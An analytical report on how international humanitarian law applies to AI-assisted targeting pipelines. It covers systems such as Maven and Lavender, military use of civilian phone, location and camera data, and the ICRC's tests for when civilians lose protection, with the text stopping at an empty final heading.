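# AI intelligence pipelines and the protection of civilians under the law of war

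## The law that protects civilians and the way AI systems select targets

Armed forces now use software to find targets in the data that people leave behind in ordinary life. In a city at war, for example, an enemy intelligence service might obtain a man's phone records, which show whom he calls and which masts his phone connects to as he moves about. A program then compares his records with those of men the service already believes are fighters. He shares contacts with several of them, he changed his phone last month, and he has slept at four addresses since the spring. The program gives him a high score, which puts him on a list of people to attack. Journalists have described Lavender, an Israeli army system, as working roughly this way in Gaza.

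A man whose phone records show that he moves often and is in contact with fighters may be a fighter himself. He may just as well be a shopkeeper who has a few fighters among his customers and whom the bombing has driven from house to house. The law of war permits an attack on the fighter but forbids one on the shopkeeper, so the users of an intelligence pipeline, the chain of steps that leads from the phone records to a proposed target, have to tell the two apart.

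### Whom the law protects

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight. *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the basics. The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation whose interpretations of the law are influential but not binding. IHL applies as soon as the facts amount to an armed conflict. It applies equally to all sides, so an aggressor and its victim have the same duties towards civilians. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state had the right to go to war.

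An international armed conflict arises when one state uses force against another. A non-international armed conflict is fought between a government and an armed group, or between armed groups. IHL governs such fighting only once the violence is intense enough and the group organised enough, so it does not cover a riot. Both kinds of conflict can occur at the same time. Human Rights Watch (2026) classifies the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran as an international conflict between those three states. Israel's fighting with Hezbollah in Lebanon and with the Houthis in Yemen is non-international.

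The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 43, combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. Those forces include every organised group under a command that answers to that party. Under Article 50, a civilian is anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a few related categories, such as certain militias. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian, and a population remains civilian even if some fighters live among it. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Lawyers dispute the scope of this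 exception.

An enemy may attack soldiers at any time, even when they are asleep, because they belong to the armed forces. This does not apply to soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded or captive. Civilians keep their protection even if they support the war and pay taxes towards it.

Armed groups are harder to fit into this scheme. Lawyers widely accept that an attacker may treat members of an organised armed group much like soldiers, but they disagree over whether that covers every member or only those with a lasting combat role. These groups often fight without uniforms and do not publish membership lists, so an attacker has to infer who belongs from what people do and whom they know. This makes phone records attractive evidence.

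Three principles govern the attack itself:

- **Distinction:** an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** an attacker must hold back if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions:** an attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful.

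"Feasible", on the ICRC's reading, means possible in practice, given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

AP I had 174 parties in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024), but the United States, Israel and Iran are not among them. All three must still follow most of its rules on attacks because those rules are also customary law, meaning a general practice that states accept as law. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer on targeting in the Iran war, says the treaty's core provisions on targeting "generally reflect" custom, wording that leaves room for argument about particular clauses. Custom matters even more in non-international conflicts, where the treaties contain fewer rules, and it binds the armed groups in those conflicts as well as the states.

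### From collected data to a strike

Armed forces organise targeting in different ways, and some systems merge steps that others keep separate. In outline, a pipeline that ends in a strike has seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Calls, locations, messages, camera and drone footage | Raw records | Intelligence staff, who choose what to gather |
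| Fusion | Raw records from many sources | One profile of a person, or one map of an area | Software, under matching rules that its designers wrote |
| Scoring or detection | Profiles or images | A score for a person, or a label on an object | A model, trained on examples that people chose |
| Nomination | Scores and labels | A list of proposed targets | Whoever sets the cut-off score, or an analyst who picks from the labels |
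| Approval | A proposed target and the evidence for it | A yes or a no | A commander or another officer with that authority |
| Location | An approved target | A place and a time | Tracking software, with or without an analyst to confirm |
| Strike | A place, a time and a choice of weapon | The attack, and footage of its effects | The commander who orders it and the crew who carry it out |

Much of the data entering the pipeline is incidental civilian data, which people produced for their own purposes and a military later uses as intelligence. Fusion then combines records that seem to concern the same person. If the man in the example lends his phone to his brother for a week, the brother's calls and movements become part of the man's profile. No later step corrects this mistake unless someone goes back to the raw records.

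Detection and scoring occupy the same place in the chain but pose different legal problems. A detection model marks an object in an image, such as a missile launcher. A launcher is a military objective by its nature, so the main question is whether the label is right, and an analyst can often settle that by looking at the image. A house is harder to assess because it becomes a military objective only through its location, use or intended use, and an image of the roof may show none of these. A scoring model rates a person on proxy features, such as changing phones, that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make someone a lawful target. An analyst can confirm that a man changed his phone without learning whether he fights.

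At the nomination stage, an officer must set the score above which a name goes on the list, and may never see any of the names. Lowering the cut-off lengthens the list and normally raises the share of people on it who do not belong there.

Only human targets have to be located late in the chain. A detected launcher already has coordinates, but a man on a list still has to be found after an officer approves him as a target. That may take days, and by then he may be at home with his family. The attacker's legal duties continue during that time. Article 57 of AP I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

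### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A pipeline of this kind is a decision-support system as long as a human formally decides on each attack. An autonomous weapon, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI describe it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Autonomous weapons have long dominated the debate, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) remark in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have received comparatively little attention.

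Decision-support tools and autonomous weapons can be technically similar. One detection model could feed an analyst's screen or a weapon's guidance, and the legal label would depend on whether a person stands between the detection and the shot. That person's contribution can vary. In a report comparing the two kinds of system in targeting, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute defines decision-support tools as those that provide information to assist military decisions, but it also notes that they can shape those decisions (SIPRI, 2025). An officer who approves nearly every target on a list still makes the decision, even if the software selected most of the targets.

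Legal responsibility stays with people in either case. The duty to verify in Article 57 falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC insists that humans remain answerable for decisions to use force. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, accepted this principle in March 2026, writing that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added in the same statement that AI can cut work that took hours or even days to seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

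### The Maven Smart System

Cooper was writing less than two weeks into the Iran war, in which US forces relied on the Maven Smart System. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the platform's history in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took its place and now builds the platform. Maven is the name of the wider programme, which includes software that recognises targets in imagery. The Smart System displays those detections and many other feeds on one screen.

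In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed the platform data from 179 sources, according to CSIS, which takes the figure from the journalist Katrina Manson. For the Iran war, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications among the inputs. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on a smaller military news site, adds social media posts. Of these inputs, communications and social media posts are the most likely to include data that civilians produced.

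CSIS describes how a user works with Maven, largely from the Pentagon's public demonstrations. A computer-vision model finds a possible target in a live satellite or drone feed and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the box, and the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Before Maven, this work took eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, answers questions about the data, and a former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. These accounts mostly concern objects in images, and none shows Maven giving named individuals a score like the one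 in the case of the man with the phone.

A restriction on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support, even when that support helps to choose what to bomb. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Yet the press reported that US forces were using Claude through Maven in Iran.

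US forces used Maven on a new scale in Iran. CSIS credits the system with helping them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what it says was possible before Maven existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of people using the platform had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

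Maven's performance in the war is harder to establish. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, while the New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities. "Helped to strike" could mean that the software found a target, or only that it matched an aircraft to a target that analysts had known about for years.

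### Three questions about scores, data and speed

An AI system's score measures how closely a person's data resemble the data of known fighters, but the legal test depends on whether the person belongs to a fighting force or on what they are doing at the time. Resemblance can be evidence of these facts, and commanders in war always act on incomplete evidence. The dispute is over how much weight to give this kind of evidence and what an attacker must do when it leaves room for doubt.

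Whether civilians lose protection when an armed force uses their data depends on whether they directly participated in hostilities. Someone whose phone reports its position to a mast has done nothing for either side, even if an analyst later finds the position useful. Someone who photographs a tank and sends the picture to the opposing army may be participating directly, since Just Security lists relaying target intelligence as an example of direct participation. People who post a video for their neighbours or leave a location setting switched on fall between these two cases.

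A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half, but that figure understates the time available to meet the duty to check each one. Planners had probably studied many of the first day's targets before the war began, and different teams can check different targets at once. There is also a serious argument that faster software helps civilians. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalls that his analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collects the data leaves more time to examine each target, and CSIS maintains that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour.

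The evidence that CSIS offers for the gain, however, measures how much work a small staff can do, not how often it is right. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the output of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. A force can use the hours it saves to check targets more carefully or to find more of them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems primarily to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If he is right, they may have no more time to check each target than before. The US strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war shows the harm that hitting a wrong target can do.

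## Civilian data as a source of military intelligence

An intelligence pipeline can only score people whose data an army has collected. In the past, armies mostly listened to people they already suspected, because storage was expensive and someone had to listen to each conversation. Cheaper storage and software that transcribes and translates speech have largely removed these limits. An army can now collect everyone's data first and decide later whose to examine.

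### Phone calls and call records

Phones produce both content, which is what people say and write, and metadata, which records who contacted whom, when, and through which mast. Metadata takes up far less space and is easier for software to compare, but content can show what a contact was about.

The fullest public account of an army storing content on a mass scale concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian (*‘A million calls an hour’*) and +972 Magazine (*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*) published a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Using leaked Microsoft files and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence, the reporters found that since 2022 the unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of millions of calls a day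 by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Previously the unit had to choose its targets in advance, and its own servers held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. With cloud storage it could keep the calls of millions of people, typically for about a month but longer when it wished. Officers could then listen to calls a man had made before they became interested in him.

Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One of them said that when officers planned to strike someone in a crowded area, they would examine calls made by people nearby. This could help them estimate how many civilians the strike would endanger, but it could also reveal more targets. A 2025 Associated Press report, carried by Fortune, described the army using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which staff could then cross-check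 with the army's own AI targeting systems.

Microsoft at first said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president told employees that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). The investigators had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the final report published in June 2026, did not change those findings.

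Microsoft and its lawyers reviewed only the company's business records, not the ministry's files, because company policy protects customers' content. Their findings therefore confirm that the ministry used the storage and AI services, but not what it stored or how it used the material. According to the leaked files, the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may belong to other units. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of the services it supplied and then cut off.

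The existence of a large store is well established, and the claim that it held civilians' calls rests on several insiders and on documents that mention audio files. The claim about airstrikes rests on the insiders alone, and neither outlet tied the archive to a particular strike. Microsoft's decision may not have ended the collection, since the company's final report mentions press accounts that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

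Metadata was used to track Americans during the 2026 Iran war. Gary Miller, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined attempts to locate US personnel through SS7, the signalling system that phone networks use to connect calls and support roaming. The same technique works on anyone's phone. Citizen Lab's *US Military Smartphones Targeted Through Roaming and Ad Tech* (2026) reports Miller's conclusion that at least some of the attempts can be linked to an Iranian phone operator.

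### Location data that armies buy

An army may be able to buy data instead of intercepting it. Many phone apps record their users' locations and pass them to companies that resell the data, mainly to advertisers. Motherboard's *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* (2020) traced some of this data to US Special Operations Command. The apps involved in the trade included a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, a Muslim dating app, a storm tracker and a tool for levelling shelves. The military obtained location data through Babel Street, a company whose product Locate X displays it, and through the data broker X-Mode.

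CircleID's *U.S. Military Is Buying Location Data of People Around the World* (2020) recounts that a spokesperson for the command confirmed the purchase. The command said only that the software supported special forces missions overseas, which could mean anything from planning a safe route to finding a person to kill.

Axios' *U.S. military buys app tracking data from private services* (2020) described the purchases as legal. But according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), a report to the US director of national intelligence found that US spy agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the report also said that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had produced the same result.

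In April 2026, US Central Command told Congress that it had received several threat reports about an adversary exploiting commercial location data to target or watch Americans. Lawfare, a US national security law site, considers Iran the likely culprit. Iran and allied militias hit hotels in the Gulf during the war and injured US personnel and contractors, but experts told the Financial Times that nobody could yet attribute a specific attack to digital surveillance (*US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech*).

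### Cameras, posts and registries

Street and home cameras give an army a live view of a place it cannot reach. In January 2024, Ukraine's security service said that Russian intelligence had hacked two residential cameras in Kyiv and used them to watch air defences and infrastructure during a missile attack. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Refael Franco, a former deputy head of Israel's cyber directorate, warned that Iran was trying to connect to private cameras to see where its missiles had landed. Both accounts come from the country under attack, so they are weaker evidence than the documents in the Microsoft case. In both accounts, the owners had installed the cameras for purposes such as watching a car park or a front door.

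Social media posts are the easiest data to collect because people publish them themselves. In 2018 the fitness app Strava released a map of its users' exercise routes, built from 13 trillion location points. Wilson and Donnelly recount in *Smart Phones and Current Developments in Cyberwarfare* that the map revealed the outlines of secret sites in Syria, Niger and Afghanistan, where soldiers had jogged around their bases. During the Iran war, Chinese firms, some with links to China's armed forces, combined AI with open data to sell information on the movements of US ships and aircraft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The firms clearly marketed this material, but it is less clear whether any army used it in combat. Deliberately sending a sighting to an army, as users of Ukraine's reporting app do, raises a separate legal question.

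Governments and aid agencies keep registries of people who need something from them, recording names, addresses, family ties, and often fingerprints or iris scans. Palestinians use an Israeli military app called Al Munasseq to request permits to work, obtain medical care or visit relatives. In December 2026, two campaign groups alleged that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands run security functions for the app, citing internal records that Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed (Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). Their complaint is about control over movement and does not show that the army picks targets from the registry. Registries can also change hands, as they did when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and gained control of biometric systems that foreign donors had helped the previous government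 build.

### The case that armies may collect freely

IHL has few rules on gathering intelligence. One of the oldest, Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, permits "measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country". The Regulations bind all states as customary law. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence in targeting, Marchant (2019) finds that IHL does not define the role of intelligence, despite its importance in war. IHL also has no general rule on privacy. In the foreword to *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (Buchan and Lubin, eds., 2022), Ann Väljataga, who led a NATO-affiliated research project on the subject, calls IHL "surprisingly silent" on the right to privacy.

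The rules on attacks do not restrict the copying of civilian data either. Article 49 of AP I defines attacks as acts of violence, and copying a phone record is not violent. An army that copies a record without deleting it also does not damage anything, so the dispute over whether data count as a civilian object is largely irrelevant. Even sending a spy does not violate IHL, although an enemy state that captures the spy may punish them.

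There is also a humanitarian argument for collection. Article 57 requires attackers to verify their targets, which they cannot do without information. An army that knows which families live in a building is better placed to spare them than one that knows only that a fighter entered it. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual takes the permissive view. It restates the rule in Article 24 and adds that collectors must not break specific prohibitions, such as the ban on torture.

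### The case for legal limits

Those who want limits on data collection often start from the duty of constant care. Article 57(1) of AP I requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians "in the conduct of military operations", a broader phrase than "attacks". The ICRC's 1987 commentary takes it to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, which would seem to cover building a target list. Asaf Lubin has argued that the duty extends to how armed forces handle data. On that reading, an army would have to collect only the data it needs, keep it secure, correct mistakes and delete records it no longer needs.

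This would matter for the man who lent his phone to his brother, because the mistake in his profile began as careless data handling long before anyone planned an attack. Combining data also creates risks. ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, acknowledges that data that seem harmless individually can raise serious privacy concerns when combined.

The weak point in applying the duty of constant care to civilian data is the word "spare". The drafters of the 1977 Additional Protocol I were thinking of death, injury and destruction, and they put the duty in an article about precautions in attack. If "spare" covers only physical harm, the duty requires an army to prevent data errors that could get someone killed, but does not protect privacy for its own sake. States broadly accept the duty, but it is mainly scholars who extend it to data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing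 Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends that states keep data gathered in breach of human rights out of targeting systems.

People under occupation have firmer protection. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention entitles them to respect for their persons, honour and family rights, although it allows an occupier to take necessary measures of control and security. Article 31 forbids physical or moral coercion to obtain information from them. Threatening to reveal what someone said on an intercepted call is coercion, although the interception itself is not. Every state has joined the Geneva Conventions, but Israel disputes that the Fourth Convention formally applies to the West Bank and Gaza, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004.

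Human rights law also protects privacy. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy or correspondence. The United States, Israel and Iran are parties to the treaty. The United States and Israel maintain that it does not bind them outside their territory, but the International Court of Justice has held that it can bind states abroad, including in occupied territory. According to Väljataga, most states and experts accept that both human rights law and IHL apply to cyber activities connected with an armed conflict. How the two bodies of law interact remains unsettled.

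How far the right to privacy protects civilians in war depends on how one interprets IHL's silence on privacy. If IHL has no rule on the matter, human rights law continues to apply as it does in peacetime. But if Article 24 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which permits intelligence gathering, is the special rule for wartime, it takes priority and the right to privacy offers little protection. The text of Article 24 supports this permissive reading, but the states that agreed to it had scouts and balloons in mind, and it is a stretch to read it as their consent to recording an entire population's conversations.

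### Copying a whole population's call records

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group in a territory with two million phone users, 4,000 of whom are fighters. The army obtains a copy of every call record for the past year. For each fighter in the data, there are 499 people who are not fighters.

On the permissive view the army may do this, provided the measure is "necessary", as Article 24 requires. A critic could object that it is not, and that the army should start from the phones of known fighters and follow their contacts outwards, leaving most people's records alone. The army would reply that this method misses fighters who avoid known contacts, and that it cannot look back at a newly discovered fighter's calls unless it has kept everyone's. Both points are reasonable, and Article 24 gives no outside body the power to decide between them.

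If the duty of constant care applied to data, the army could probably still copy it, but would have to set a date for deleting the records of people who never came under suspicion, restrict what its staff may search for, and check for mistaken identity before acting on a match. The one-month storage period reported for Unit 8200 looks like a condition of this kind, but it offers little protection if the unit can extend it whenever it chooses.

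Privacy law would impose stricter requirements than the law of war, but it does not ban the collection of civilian data outright. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a case about peacetime surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required safeguards from start to finish, including approval by a body independent of the government. The court's rulings do not bind the United States, Israel or Iran, and an army in the middle of a battle would struggle to meet that standard. That difficulty does not excuse an occupier that has governed a territory for decades.

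Under the law that states now accept, the army is probably allowed to copy the records while the fighting lasts. Its legal position is much weaker if it occupies the territory and keeps running the archive as a routine tool of government. Even if the army copied or kept the records illegally, that alone would not make it unlawful to attack a fighter it found through them, because IHL has no rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence.

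The law of the country where the data are stored may be a more practical constraint. +972 Magazine reports that Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. The groups behind the complaint about the permit app have also gone to the Dutch data protection authority. Such laws apply to the company that holds the data, so an army that can afford its own servers can avoid them.

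### Harm without a strike

Most people in a mass archive will never be the target of an attack, but the archive can still harm them. Sources from Unit 8200 told the Guardian that colleagues had used stored calls from the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killing them after the fact. One source said that when officers wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason, they found the excuse in the archive. The same source, an intelligence officer who served in the West Bank, told +972 Magazine that almost nobody in the territories was still "clean" in the eyes of intelligence. These accounts come from unnamed insiders and do not show how often this happened. Several sources also said that the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks, although it failed to prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

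The officer's remark about "clean" people describes a general problem with large archives. Over months of phone calls, almost anyone will say something angry, joke about violence or speak to a cousin the army suspects. An army that has recorded everyone can therefore choose a person first and look through the recordings for a reason afterwards, whereas an army that records only suspects needs a reason before it starts listening.

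People who know or suspect that an army is listening may also use their phones differently. Some will call their relatives less, leave the phone at home or swap it for another. This is dangerous in a war, because people need their phones to receive evacuation warnings and call ambulances. Swapping phones may also backfire by raising a person's score in a model that treats a change of phone as a sign of being a fighter. It is hard to measure how many civilians behave this way, because those who avoid surveillance have good reason not to discuss it with researchers.

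Disputes over data can also interrupt aid. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its food distribution in Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, affecting about 850,000 people. The agency wanted to register recipients by fingerprint and iris scan to stop officials diverting food, but the Houthi authorities who controlled the city objected to a foreign body holding the data. Deliveries resumed about two months later, after the two sides agreed on registration.

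## When a civilian may lawfully be attacked

An army with a year of call records might suspect thousands of people, but it may lawfully attack only those who have lost civilian protection. People lose that protection only while they belong to a fighting force or, as civilians, while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The time limit for civilians comes from the words "unless and for such time as" in Article 51(3) of AP I. Article 13(3) of Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on non-international conflicts, repeats them. The basic rule is also customary law, although governments disagree about the words "for such time".

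While civilians take a direct part in hostilities, an attacker may aim at them and need not count their deaths as incidental harm. They lose protection so that armed forces can deal with a military threat, not as a punishment. A civilian who fired a mortar last year and has since given up fighting may face trial, but is not a lawful target. Neither treaty defines "direct", and states have mostly decided its meaning case by case.

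### The ICRC's three tests

The best-known attempt at a definition is the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote it after five meetings with legal experts between 2003 and 2008. The experts disagreed so sharply that a significant number asked the ICRC to remove their names. The ICRC then published the text as solely its own view.

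Under the Guidance, an act is direct participation only if it passes all three of these tests:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
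- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to help one side and disadvantage another by causing that harm.

A lookout who tells an ambush party that a convoy is coming meets all three criteria for direct participation in hostilities. The warning hurts nobody by itself, but it is an integral part of the ambush and is meant to help one side against the other. This is true even if the party had other lookouts and could have managed without this one.

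A financier fails the test of causation. The group may be unable to fight without his money, but the money only builds its capacity, and other people have to buy the weapons and use them. The ICRC applies the same reasoning to a cook who feeds fighters at the front, even though he cooks at the same time and place as the fighting.

A civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The enemy may still attack the truck on the road to the port, because ammunition is a military objective, but it must weigh the driver's likely death as harm to a civilian.

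The bomb-maker is the most disputed example. In the ICRC's view, planting or detonating a roadside bomb is direct participation, but assembling or storing one in a workshop is not, even though an unbroken chain of events may lead from the workshop to the explosion. If the bomb-maker is preparing a weapon for a specific attack, however, the ICRC treats the preparation as part of the attack and therefore as direct participation.

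The threshold of harm is low where the harm is military. Clearing the enemy's mines or tapping its high command's phones is enough, but refusing to act as an informant is not. The nexus test excludes acts whose purpose is not to help one side by harming the other. Refugees who block a road while fleeing are not taking part in hostilities, even if they badly delay an army, but civilians who block it to help insurgents escape may be. The test depends on the purpose of the act rather than the person's private motives, so even a civilian whom a group forces to fight can lose protection. A driver who does not know that his vehicle carries a bomb remains protected.

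### When participation begins and ends

The ICRC counts preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it as part of direct participation in hostilities. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a raid the next day is direct participation, even if the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving the same bombs to a storehouse for some later use is not. Participation ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to ordinary work.

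A civilian who joins an attack on Monday night regains protection after returning home and loses it again on setting out for another attack on Friday. Lawyers call this the revolving door. The ICRC defends it as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law because civilians who fight now and then are hard to predict. Even someone who has taken part several times, willingly or under pressure, may not do so again. This reasoning is in tension with the use of software that rates people on their past behaviour.

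### Continuous combat function

The "revolving door", by which civilians regain protection whenever they stop taking a direct part in hostilities, does not apply to members of an organised armed group. If it did, they could attack at night and be safe by day, while the soldiers they fight could be targeted day and night. The ICRC therefore accepts that members may be targeted at any time, but it counts as members only those whose lasting role is to take a direct part in hostilities, which it calls a continuous combat function.

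A combat role in an armed group can involve preparing or commanding attacks as well as carrying them out. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can have such a role before attacking anyone. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not have one unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. The same applies to people who make or smuggle weapons outside specific operations. A cook who travels with the group all year remains a civilian but runs a high risk of dying in an attack on the fighters nearby.

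The ICRC gives less guidance on how an attacker should recognise a combat function. Uniforms, certain weapons or repeated participation in attacks can reveal one. Membership must not depend on "abstract affiliation, family ties" or other criteria that invite error or abuse. A member can leave without announcing it, for instance by moving away permanently and returning to civilian life.

### The critics and Melzer's replies

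In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques of the Guidance and a reply by Melzer. One critic was Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who had taken part in the expert meetings and withdrawn his name. Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, argues that the ICRC's test of causation is too narrow. Gathering tactical intelligence on the battlefield is plainly direct participation, yet the harm may be more than one causal step away, because other people may first have to combine the intelligence with further reports, analyse it and send it to the troops.

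Schmitt would drop the phrase and ask only whether the act, by a group or a single person, is an integral part of the fighting. Under that test, someone making a bomb for use soon and nearby is a lawful target, but a worker in a distant ammunition factory is not. Schmitt reports that nearly all the experts with military experience, or from governments at war, agreed that the bomb-maker is a lawful target.

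Melzer replied that critics were reading "one causal step" in isolation. The Guidance also covers acts that cause harm only in combination with other acts, and it gives transmitting tactical intelligence as an example. This covers the battlefield observer but not a bomb-maker who supplies anyone who asks. The military argument for attacking the bomb-maker is strong, because an army that lets the bomb leave the workshop may not find it again until it explodes. But the phrase "soon and nearby" in Schmitt's answer is a matter of degree, and two officers could draw the line in different places.

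Bill Boothby, a Royal Air Force lawyer, criticised the revolving door, arguing that a civilian who persistently takes part in hostilities should not regain protection between attacks. In a companion article, *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Schmitt adds the practical objection that an attacker who recognises someone from an earlier battle cannot know whether that person fights continuously or only from time to time. Melzer replies that the treaty's phrase "for such time" would mean little if one act could remove protection indefinitely. He also points out that people who fight regularly for an organised group fall under the membership rule anyway. The dispute therefore mainly concerns people who fight repeatedly but on their own or with loose ties to a group.

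The argument over membership matters more for target lists. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian armed forces' legal branch, argued that a group's supply and support staff should count as members, as they do in a regular army. To make the same point, Schmitt notes that the enemy may attack an army's cook at any time but an armed group's cook only while he takes part in the fighting, even if nobody doubts that he belongs to the group. Critics argue that this difference rewards the side that already hides among civilians.

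Melzer replied that regular armies train and arm their cooks to fight when necessary, and that an armed group's cook with the same duty would have a combat function too. This removes only some of the inequality, because an attacker may kill a soldier without asking about his duties. The ICRC's best reason for accepting the rest is the practical one that an army has enlistment records and uniforms, while an armed group may have neither, and many people around it help because of family ties or fear. Schmitt answers that membership is sometimes beyond doubt, for instance when an army captures a membership list, and that the law already has a rule for cases of doubt.

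The fiercest criticism concerned a section on how much force an attacker may use against someone who has lost protection. The ICRC limits that force to what is actually necessary in the circumstances. Its example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting information to an air force. If the opposing side firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest the caller without extra risk. W. Hays Parks, who advised the Pentagon on the law of war, called the section legally incorrect and beyond the experts' mandate. He argued that no treaty rule requires soldiers to consider capture before they attack a lawful target. Melzer replied that the limit follows from the principles of military necessity and humanity, and that it does not require troops to take additional risks. Parks is right about the treaty text, which contains no express rule of this kind.

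The following table compares the answers under the ICRC's narrower tests with those under Schmitt's wider ones.

| Person | Narrower tests | Wider tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout at an ambush | Target during the ambush | The same |
| Driver taking ammunition to a firing position | Target during the delivery | The same |
| Bomb-maker in a workshop | Protected unless preparing a specific attack | Target if the bomb is for use soon and nearby |
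| Financier | Protected | Protected as an outsider, but a target as a member of the armed group |
| Cook for an armed group | Protected unless he also fights | Target at any time as a member |

### The American and Israeli tests

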